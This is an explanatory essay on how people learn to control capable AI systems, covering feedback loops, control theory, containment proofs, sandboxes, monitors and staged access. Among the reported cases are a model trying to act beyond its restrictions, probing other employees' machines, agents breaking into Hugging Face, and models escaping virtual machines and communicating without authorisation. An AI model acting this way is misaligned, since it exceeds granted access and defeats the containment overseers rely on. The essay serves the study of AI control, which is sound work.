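# Learning to control increasingly capable AI systems

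## What it means to learn to control an AI system

Control of an AI system is the ability of people to keep its effects within limits they have set, and to correct or stop it when it exceeds them. Engineers have that ability with most machines before switching them on, because they designed the parts and know how the parts behave. An AI model, however, is trained by attempting tasks. A training procedure scores each attempt and adjusts a vast set of internal numbers so that the next one goes better. Holden Karnofsky points out in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that the finished system can be good at its task while nobody really knows how or why. Learning to control an AI system therefore means acquiring control by observing and correcting the system in use, without full knowledge of it beforehand.

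The problem is most severe for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier systems as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. This range is part of the difficulty, because no one can list in advance everything people will ask of them. Many of these models now work as agents, meaning AI models that act through tools, such as a browser or a code environment, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, identifies this ability to act on the surrounding world as what separates agents from earlier generative AI. An agent's mistake can do harm directly, such as by deleting a file, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person relies on it.

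### Control, oversight and alignment

Writers on AI often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes a definition of control that includes oversight, from the International AI Safety Report, which is written by a large group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines control as the ability to exercise oversight over a system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways.

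*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control works before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. It includes programmed limits, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and shutdown procedures. Oversight is either a matter of governance or happens after the fact, and it serves to detect failures, repair the damage, or give companies a reason to avoid the next failure. It includes audits, accident reports and liability. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, also counts as oversight, because finding a weakness does not remove it. This distinction leads to the paper's most useful claim, that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control behind it. For example, an alarm that alerts an engineer prevents nothing if the engineer has no way to intervene.

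The line between oversight and control is not always sharp. A factory with a human inspector checking finished products is either one system with a control inside it or a production process with oversight attached, depending on where management draws the system's boundary. For most purposes it is enough to ask who has the power to intervene. Oversight is observing and assessing what a system does, with or without that power, while control includes it.

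People can watch a system the whole time and still not control it. Sometimes the system acts so fast that it causes harm before a person understands what is happening. Sometimes the person watching cannot understand what they see. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes code in a complex system, where watching the changes achieves little because even the system's developers often do not understand what a change will do. And sometimes a firm employs a person to approve whatever the system has already determined, which Manheim and Homewood regard as a veneer of oversight on an automatic process.

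An AI system can keep running for some time after a concern about it surfaces. In August 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before the company expected them to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI also had a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Unless OpenAI tightened the August rule in between, deciding to stop could still take most of an hour, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

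A car's fuel injector runs too quickly for anyone to supervise, but engineers can control it by fixing its limits in advance, because they can specify every situation it will meet. Nobody can specify every situation a general-purpose agent will meet, so controlling one requires human observation.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's own aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. An aligned system may behave well even when nobody controls it, but its good behaviour is then the only protection people have. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A badly aligned system in a sandbox, by contrast, is under control as long as the sandbox contains it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's engineers treat monitoring,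 alignment and security as separate safeguards. Monitoring detects bad behaviour, alignment makes it less likely, and security limits what the system can reach.

Observers may be unable to tell whether an AI system behaves well because its aims are good or because its limits leave it no choice. This matters to people learning to control the system because widening its access removes the limits without changing its aims.

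### The learning loop

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that control in engineering usually works through feedback, in which a mechanism measures what a running system does and adjusts it to keep it on course despite disturbances. People learning to control an AI system are part of a slower feedback loop of the same kind.

1. Limit what the system can reach and do, and who can use it.
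2. Observe what it does within those limits.
3. Infer how it would behave with more access.
4. Widen access if the evidence supports it, and narrow access if it does not.
5. Repeat from the new limits.

A software company might bring in an agent to work on its code and at first let it only read the code and answer questions about it. Engineers ask it questions they can already answer and check the log of files it opened. The worst likely error is a wrong answer. After a few weeks they conclude that the agent understands the code and keeps to the files they pointed it at, so they let it propose changes, each of which an engineer reads before it goes in. From these reviews they learn how often the proposals contain faults, what kind of faults, and whether the agent changes things outside the request. If 400 proposals pass without a serious fault, the company lets the agent change one part of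 the code without review, with automatic tests running and a way to restore the previous version. If one of those changes corrupts customer invoices, the engineers restore the old code, limit the agent to proposing changes again, look for the cause, add a test that would have caught it, and repeat the process.

The third step matters most here. Weeks of careful reading are weak evidence about how an agent will write. The 400 proposals are better evidence, but the agent made them while someone was checking every change, and they exclude any fault the reviewers did not know how to look for. The company also sees less after the last widening, because engineers who used to read each change in advance now mostly see effects. Some developers want a decision like this to rest on a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured,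 evidence-based argument about risk.

AI companies run the same loop on their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains a model in sandboxes during research, then tests its alignment and monitors it closely when staff use it internally. Once the model is released, the company must also guard against misuse at scale. IT之家 reports that employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, and at that stage OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring. OpenAI also restricts access. In September 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access that its isolation should have prevented, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

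### Two senses of learning from a system

People learn about a system by watching it, as the engineers did with the agent's proposals. They can also learn from a system as they would from a teacher or an assistant, for example when the agent explains what an old piece of code is for, or when another model points out a fault that the human reviewer missed.

Help of this sort becomes more important as the work gets harder for people to judge. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), quoting Bowman and colleagues, defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Karnofsky illustrates how such help could work with the example of an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell the honest candidates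 from the crooks. If the candidates criticise one another, the child may only have to check some basic facts.

It is unclear how far this works in practice. The *Comprehension Audits* paper reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Less formal help from AI is already common. Casper and Mindermann find that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight.

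People also need to have learned something about a system to be helped by it. When the agent explains its own change to a reviewer, the explanation might be wrong, like any of its other outputs. A reviewer who accepts the explanation learns about the code only if it is true, and needs some independent reason to believe it.

### For and against learning by use

Many developers expect people to learn to control AI as they did other dangerous technologies, by using it and correcting what goes wrong. Steam boilers burst and aircraft crashed for decades, and engineers studied the wreckage to develop design standards and inspection rules that nobody could have written beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues this from the company's own experience. During limited internal use of a model meant for very long tasks, staff saw unwanted behaviour that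 their tests had missed, including attempts to act outside the model's restrictions. They paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training, added a monitor that follows a whole course of action instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some of the learning has to happen in use. The episode supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the fixes worked, because OpenAI was judging its own fixes after only several weeks of renewed use.

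The opposing position is that the method fails if there is even one mistake that people cannot undo. Boilers and aircraft failed one at a time, and the people who learned from each failure were still in charge afterward. This side worries about loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report, as summarized by the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes as a hypothetical case where a system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. The objection holds even if such a failure is unlikely, provided it could happen as access widens without a smaller failure of the same kind coming first. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that failures its evaluations miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

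### What has to be true for the loop to work

Whether learning by use is reasonable in a given case depends on five conditions. If any of them fails, people can keep repeating the loop without gaining control.

Errors must be survivable. Manheim and Homewood use bank fraud as an example of when late detection is good enough, because the bank can often still reverse the transaction. Late detection is not good enough where nobody can reverse the harm or repair its consequences.

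An AI system's behaviour must be visible to the people overseeing it. Manheim and Homewood consider detecting failures the one thing that every form of oversight needs. They note that another review may catch a fallible reviewer's mistake, but more reviewing will not help if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that models have become more difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable, so failures may be getting harder to detect.

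Learning to control an AI system requires that its past behaviour predict its future behaviour. A self-driving car might have an excellent record under a safety plan that assumes someone on board can take over in heavy rain. If its owner starts using it to send children to school on their own, the plan no longer works, because the children can't take over, even though the car hasn't changed. An AI model may also behave differently in tests and in real use if it can tell them apart.

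Corrections must take effect. After its pause, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, though the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions on each replay. Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure of the whole process, which multiplies the share of activity that supervision covers, the share of failures it detects there, and the share of detected failures that people remedy. If these shares are 90, 80 and 90 per cent, people remedy only about 65 per cent of failures.

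People must learn to control an AI system faster than it changes. If the software company needs three months to understand its agent and the supplier replaces the underlying model every two, each model will be replaced before the engineers understand it. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio calls the gap between the pace of the technology and people's ability to implement effective safeguards a "critical challenge". Developers can close some of the gap by slowing down. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Whether 14 days is enough depends on how much anyone can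 learn about a new model in that time. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model only after staff had begun to use it.

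## Checking whether the system can be learned while it runs

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has a simple model of the race between learning about a system and losing control of it. It needs one equation:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

The state x is how far the system is from the engineer's target at time step t, and the input u is what the engineer does in that step. The number a determines how the deviation changes if nobody acts, and b determines how strongly and in which direction the input moves it. For example, in a chemical reactor that is running hot, x could be the degrees above the target temperature and u the setting of a coolant valve.

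If a is between 0 and 1, deviations shrink and the system is stable. If a is above 1, they grow. A deviation of 1 passes 100 after 12 steps if a is 1.5, and after 49 steps if a is 1.1. An engineer who knows a and b can stop the growth through feedback by setting u to −(a/b)·x, which brings the next deviation to zero. If the reactor fails at 100 degrees over target, an engineer who does not know b has to learn it within those 12 or 49 steps.

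A wrong guess can be worse than leaving the valve alone. Suppose a is 1.5 and nobody knows which way the valve turns, so b could be either 1 or −1. The engineer guesses 1 and sets u to −1.5x. If b is really −1, the deviation triples at every step and passes 100 after five steps, instead of the 12 it would take if nobody touched the valve.

The deadline for learning b usually comes before the moment of failure, because a valve can only open so far. If the input cannot exceed 10 and b is 1, the engineer can only recover from deviations below 20, because at 20 growth adds 10 degrees per step and the fully open valve removes 10. A deviation that starts at 1 passes 20 at step 8, so an engineer who works out b at step 9 can no longer recover, even with a perfect understanding of the reactor.

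All of this assumes that the system is observable and controllable. A system is observable if the engineer can determine its state from its measurements, which is impossible for a reactor with a broken gauge. It is controllable if its inputs can move the state wherever the engineer wants, which is impossible for a reactor with b equal to zero, because the valve then has no effect.

### Steering and probing with the same input

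The engineer can learn a by watching the system, but can learn b, the effect of the input, only by using the input. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) makes this point about systems of any size.

The engineer also learns little from small, safe inputs. Suppose random disturbances of typical size 1 also hit the reactor at every step. An input of 0.1 then shifts the state by far less than the noise, and the engineer needs about 400 of them to be 98 per cent sure of the sign of b. A single input of 2 gives the same confidence, but it risks making the deviation larger. If the deviation is 1 and a is 1.5, that input takes the state to either −0.5 or 3.5, before any disturbance.

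The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this the dual control problem in 1960. The same input has to both steer the system and probe it, and these two aims conflict. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) uses the one-number system to show how two natural approaches fall short. The first is to act as if the best current estimate of b were correct. This often causes large overshoots early on, when the estimate is poor, and the controller learns about b only by accident.

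The second approach is to act more gently the less one knows. If the engineer's best estimate of b is 1 and there is no penalty on inputs, the cautious input is −a·x/(1 + σ²), where σ², the variance of the estimate, measures its uncertainty. With a deviation of 1 and no uncertainty, the input is −1.5. With a variance of 99 it is −0.015, so weak that the variance after that step is still about 97. In the extreme case the controller does nothing, so it learns nothing and continues to do nothing. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. Similarly, a company that trusts an agent only with trivial tasks learns only how the agent handles those tasks.

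A better controller plans at least two steps ahead, so that it accounts for the future value of what it learns now. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the best first input is a small push in either direction. Even this input has no exact formula. For most systems, the optimal dual controller is practically impossible to compute, so engineers use approximations.

Rantzer derives an explicit controller, with a guaranteed bound on its performance, for a restricted case with a single input, where a is known and b lies within known bounds. No fixed proportional rule would work if the sign of b is unknown. In the one-number system, the rule u = −k·x multiplies the deviation by a − k if b is 1, and by a + k if b is −1. These multipliers average a, which is above 1, so the deviation grows without limit in at least one of the two possible systems. Rantzer's controller randomises its input when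 data is short and stops once it has enough. In a simulation with two state variables, it did nothing for the first three steps because the state was in a region where probing was not worth the disruption. It then randomised its input once and quickly learned b.

Steering well can also hide what an engineer needs to know about the system. For example, a system with a = 1.5 and b = 1 and another with a = 2.5 and b = 2 produce identical records under the rule u = −x, because the deviation halves at every step in both. Without the controller, the deviation grows by 50 per cent a step in the first system and by 150 per cent in the second. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes the same difficulty in a standard control problem, where running a nearly optimal controller does not provide enough information to find the best one. Engineers who supervise an AI agent closely and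 correct it consistently may therefore have a smooth record that very different agents could have produced.

### How much the controller must receive, and how much it must be able to do

Feedback also has to carry enough information. Suppose the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in an interval of width 1. If a is 1.5, the interval stretches to 1.5 in one step. One bit of feedback, the answer to a yes-or-no question, halves it to 0.75, so the uncertainty shrinks over time. If a is 4, the interval stretches to 4 and one bit only halves it to 2, so the uncertainty doubles every step.

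The data-rate theorem generalises this. According to *Control Capacity* (2017), a controller can stabilise the system if, and only if, it receives more than log₂ a bits per step. The paper represents the state as a string of binary digits that shift upwards as the state grows. Digits that were too small to matter become significant, and the controller must know their values to cancel them as fast as they rise. The required rate is a long-run average, so it can be a fraction. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if the controller receives one message per step from a fixed list, the list needs exactly one more entry than the whole-number part of a.

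| Growth per step (a) | Steps for a deviation of 1 to pass 100 | Bits per step must exceed | Distinct messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 49 | 0.138 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 0.585 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Less frequent feedback has to carry more information per report. If a is 1.5 and a report arrives only every third step, the deviation grows by a factor of 3.375 between reports, and the controller needs four distinct messages. If a report arrived at every step, a verdict of pass or fail would be enough. Only information about the state counts, so a company can collect millions of lines of logs per hour and still have too little information to correct a deviation if few of those lines are relevant to it.

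Information is no use to a regulator without enough different responses. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. If a regulator faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has three possible responses, it cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below four. It needs 12 responses to hold the system to one outcome.

The law assumes that different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different outcomes. An off switch breaks that assumption because it can turn many kinds of trouble into the same outcome, a system that does nothing. This makes it valuable to people who understand little about what has gone wrong, but they lose the use of the system. To correct an AI system while it runs, people must either have more ways to respond or reduce the variety of situations it meets.

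### When learning takes too much data

A system's dimension is its number of state variables, which was one for the reactor. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current variables and inputs, plus noise. It proves that for some classes of these systems, the data needed to find a stabilising rule grows exponentially with dimension, whichever learning method the engineer uses.

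The hard cases are underactuated systems, which have fewer inputs than state variables. For example, the variables may form a chain in which the input moves only the last one. Each variable then moves the one before it a step later, until the effect reaches the first, which is the one that needs steadying. Each link weakens the signal. The link to the first variable may push it up or down, and the engineer has to know which, because a rule that steadies the system in one case fails in the other. The engineer can find out only by sending a signal up the chain, but the signal is faint by the time it reaches the first variable, while random disturbances hit that variable at full strength.

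If each link passes on half the signal, every extra link quadruples the minimum amount of data. With inputs of average power 1 and a tolerated failure rate of 5 per cent, Tsiamis and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 243 observations for a chain of five variables, about 250,000 for ten, and 260 billion for 20.

Learning while controlling can harm performance for the opposite reason. Some chains amplify whatever enters them, so every probing input causes a large disturbance further up. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the performance loss, relative to a controller that knew the system from the start, can also grow exponentially with dimension.

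The data needed to learn to stabilise a system can grow exponentially with its dimension even without the faint signal in the first result. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for systems in which noise shakes every variable and identification can be easy. It constructs pairs of systems whose parameters become exponentially close as the dimension rises, so their records look almost the same, yet no single rule stabilises both. In one experiment the controller had to estimate just one unknown number, and the length of record it needed to succeed in 90 per cent of runs still rose exponentially with dimension. This result covers systems that Tsiamis and colleagues exclude, those whose deviations grow exponentially by themselves, like the reactor's.

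Both papers prove worst-case results over a class of systems, and a particular system may be much easier than the worst case. Their stabilisation results also concern a rule that the engineer learns once and then leaves fixed, so they do not directly cover an engineer who keeps adjusting it.

Structure can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. Tsiamis and colleagues show that if every link in the chain has at least some minimum strength, the amount grows at most exponentially with the controllability index, which is the number of steps before inputs can reach every part of the state. If that index grows only with the logarithm of the dimension, the amount grows no faster than a power of the dimension. Without a minimum strength, no finite amount of data is enough for every system in the class. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, had already found that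 identification is easy when inputs or noise reach every variable directly.

These numbers do not apply to an AI model, which is not a linear system of known dimension, but the structural point is useful. If people can only influence a group of agents by instructing a lead agent, which passes instructions down through several layers, a correction may have little effect by the time it reaches the agent that needed it. A developer can make the learning problem easier by designing the system so that it can inspect and instruct each agent directly.

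### Treating alignment as a feedback problem

A proposal from 2025 applies feedback control to AI systems that keep learning in use, and to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or builds its successor. Much earlier writing on alignment assumed that developers must give a system the right values before self-improvement begins, because small errors would compound afterwards. That approach looks hopeless in the one-number equation. If a is 1.1, an initial error of 1 passes 100 after 49 steps and an initial error of 0.01 passes it after 97, so making the starting point a hundred times more accurate slightly less than doubles the time available. Regular correction can hold either error near zero indefinitely.

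The proposal requires four things of developers:

- Sensors that detect when a model is drifting from its intended values, such as evaluations, red-teaming, and tools for reading the model's internal workings.
- Ways to push the model back, such as further training or direct changes to its internal activity.
- A target precise enough for developers to measure deviations from it.
- Corrections that arrive quickly compared with the rate of change.

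Developers would start from a reasonably well-aligned model, then check and correct it after each round of improvement. They would not need a full theory of how it changes, just as a thermostat works without a model of how heat moves around a house.

AI has some advantages over a reactor here. Developers can pause a model between rounds of training, which stops the growth in the equation while they think, and they can restore a saved copy and try again. Klenske and Hennig point out that simple ways of exploring can work well when a controller repeatedly returns to the same starting conditions, but that a single continuous run needs much more care. A model in a sandbox is close to the first case. Once it sends emails or moves money, restoring a saved copy does not undo the effects, so its developers are in the second case.

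The analogy is weakest at the state variable, x. A thermostat controls temperature, which has an agreed definition and way of being measured, but developers have no agreed variable for how far a model's aims have drifted. They can measure growth in capability, but a more capable model is not necessarily a less aligned one. They can also measure how often a model deceives people in a set of tests, but a feedback loop only removes the deviation it measures, so it can bring the score to zero and leave untouched any kind of deception the tests miss.

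The sign of b is also uncertain. Even the simplest controllers work only if a correction pushes in a known direction, as the proposal acknowledges. Training a model against a test for deception might make it more honest, or it might make it better at passing the test. The score improves either way, so the engineer can't tell from it whether the model has become more or less honest.

Unlike a reactor, an AI system may also model its controller, predict what will prompt a correction, and behave accordingly. Control theory can account for some opponents. Rantzer's guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the worst disturbances and the worst permitted value of b. But that adversary has to work within a linear system whose structure the engineer knows, and the bound on the damage rises with the size of the disturbances. The guarantee does not cover a system that changes how its gauge works or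 changes its own value of a by improving itself.

The feedback proposal is still better than relying on getting everything right at the start, because it gives developers a chance to find errors they did not foresee. But it lacks the guarantees of control theory, which depend on knowing what to measure and which direction a correction will move the system.

### Whether impossibility proofs settle the question

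Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider the search for such guarantees futile. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), they argue that no general procedure can guarantee containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program.

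Suppose someone had a procedure that could decide, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people. Take any program, and write a second one that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm only if the first one stops, so using the procedure to check the second program for harm would solve the halting problem for the first. No procedure can solve the halting problem for every program, so the supposed procedure cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, so perfect containment is impossible too.

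The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it rules out less than its title suggests. It shows that no procedure can correctly sort every program as harmful or harmless. A cautious procedure could still block everything it cannot prove safe, which would stop every harmful program but also some harmless ones. Similarly, although no general test for halting exists, one can still prove that a particular program stops, such as one that counts down from ten.

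Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, base their reply on this difference. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and argue that developers should instead build systems from parts already proved aligned and make sure those systems always stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so in principle a developer could check its output for every possible input. In practice there are too many inputs to check, since a 100-character prompt at eight bits per character has 2^800 possible values, a number with 241 digits.

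Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering instead. A judging program checks each output as the system runs and replaces any failing output with a harmless one. The filter guarantees that every output passes the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want. Running a model in a loop, as agents do, also removes the guarantee that it will stop, unless the developer caps the number of steps.

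Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions a more general argument that Alfonseca and colleagues also use, which is based on Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Fox replies that containment also depends on how a machine computes. Two machines can give identical outputs even though one exposes secret information in its memory while running. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of that kind, so on Fox's definition it remains open whether a general procedure could decide containment. Fox still suspects that none can, and accepts that the theorem applies if containment depends on outputs alone.

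Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the strongest recent case for pessimism in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. A more capable AI supervisor would not solve the problem, because it would need verifying too. In response to Melo and colleagues, he argues that a proof about one finite system does not extend to whatever that system becomes. But he grants that verifying one fixed system at one moment is possible in principle.

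The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI, drawing on computability and arguments from several other fields. The proofs support part of this claim by showing that no universal test for safety exists. They do not settle the question for a single system that engineers have designed to be checkable, with limits on what it can do and how it can change. But today's frontier models are not such systems, because developers train them rather than assemble them from proven parts. Developers therefore have to rely on evidence, which can become outdated when a model changes itself.

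## Limiting access so that early mistakes can be survived

People have to run a system to learn how it behaves, so they know least about it when they first run it. At that stage, nobody can estimate how likely a serious error is, but people can limit how much damage one could do by choosing what the system can access. If a company gives an agent a copy of its customer database and the agent wrecks the copy, the company can make another. This safeguard works even if the company knows nothing about the agent's aims.

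### Four kinds of limit

The most basic limit is on what a system can reach, such as files, networks, accounts and other machines. It works even when the system behaves badly. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, describes an OpenAI model that found many stuck processes and tried to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out and did nothing, but if it had run, the model's permissions would have limited the damage. In another case, OpenAI found the model searching its user's other machines for a missing resource. The model also tried to enter other employees' machines, but failed. An agent that works through a person's account can often reach everything that person can, which may be far more than its task requires.

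People can also limit what a system does without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, and it must ask the user before doing anything else. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond those limits, so a user would have faced 720 interruptions. In the newer Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent checks these actions instead. It approved 713 and denied seven, after which Codex found a safer way forward in four cases and asked the user in three. The 99 per cent approval rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the requests were harmless or the reviewer missed harmful ones.

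Limiting who may use a system mainly protects against deliberate misuse. A developer can vet a few hundred organisations, but not millions of anonymous customers.

Running more copies of an agent multiplies its errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks and does 20 tasks a day. One copy makes such an error about every 500 days, while 10,000 copies make 20 a day. OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a web page that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

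A limit is more reliable if it sits outside the AI system and outside the programs that individual staff write. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes one such limit, OpenAI's Control Room. Every research job has an identifier, and the software running the model must get permission before it produces any output. Jobs that run agents also need an approved safety justification. OpenAI presents Control Room as a way to stop jobs, but a developer could use a register like this to cap how many copies run at once. An outage doesn't remove the limit, because frontier models in research cannot produce output if Control Room fails.

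### OpenAI's four layers and three stages

OpenAI's November 2026 account describes four layers of safeguards, which include several of these limits. The layers are alignment, monitoring, security (including isolation), and blocking safeguards, such as classifiers that stop dangerous user requests and model actions.

If one layer fails, the others should still prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the four layers misses one harmful action in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same weakness defeats them all, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

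OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves towards release, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

| Stage | How people use the model | Layers that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

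OpenAI gives three reasons for imposing the tightest controls during research. Models at this stage have not finished their safety training or review. Researchers sometimes run them in larger groups than customers can. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually.

OpenAI describes internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before this step, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of past Codex work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also adds classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons, set up the same way as for public deployment.

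Before external deployment, OpenAI runs further tests, including some by outside organisations for its most capable models. After release, it also searches across accounts for misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

Moving the model out of isolation is the riskiest step in this scheme. OpenAI begins to depend on the model's alignment when the model gains access to valuable systems, but much of its evidence about that alignment comes from when the model could not reach them. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move, and how well that review protects against this risk depends heavily on what evidence the reviewers accept.

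### Why frontier training runs offline

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a decision it made after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* quotes the company's reasons, which are the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet security. Internet security matters because a model that gets out can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part in the trial, and OpenAI can't strengthen their defences in advance.

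Models still need practice with the web, because many will power agents that browse and use apps for people. OpenAI therefore built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages. Agents in training can use browsers, computer tools and code environments, but none of these connects to the live internet. The agents can communicate only with authorisation.

Three barriers contain the model: a sandbox restricts its permissions, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates its work from the real hardware, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks the internet. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack these barriers, they found ways to escape the virtual machines and to communicate with one another. The company says it has fixed the weaknesses and added checks for unauthorised collaboration. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself than to learn of them from a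 victim, but the result also shows that specialists left weaknesses in barriers they built after a serious incident.

Isolation is harder to trust when a model is good at hacking. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, so it also monitors them during research. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". As Engadget notes, OpenAI has not described what those safeguards would be, so outsiders cannot judge whether a later decision to reconnect is sound.

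### Two restricted releases

Developers can also limit who can use a model after releasing it outside the company. According to gentic.news (2026), Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos Preview for only a small, trusted group by 9 April 2026. The article links such restrictions to growing concern over autonomous hacking tools. It is a weak source, because the site labels it AI-generated and it confuses Anthropic's model with one of OpenAI's.

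OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a cyber capability threshold in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction.

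OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. It kept the most advanced cyber functions for a handful of partners it called "alpha testers". According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the company wanted to help businesses prevent attacks without empowering attackers. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to widen the group. The safeguards may also hinder ordinary users by treating legitimate work as misuse, as OpenAI warned in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

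If a developer withholds a whole model, its protection depends on choosing partners well and keeping everyone else out. If it withholds only some functions, it also has to recognise forbidden requests among the millions it receives from ordinary users, but it sees how a much wider range of people use the model.

A restricted release also produces selective evidence. By November, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had given vetted defenders access to the company's cyber models. These defenders included NATO's communications agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review that used several frontier models, some of them OpenAI's, to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as genuine. This is good evidence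 that such models help defenders, but it reveals little about what attackers would do with them, because the vetting exists to keep attackers out.

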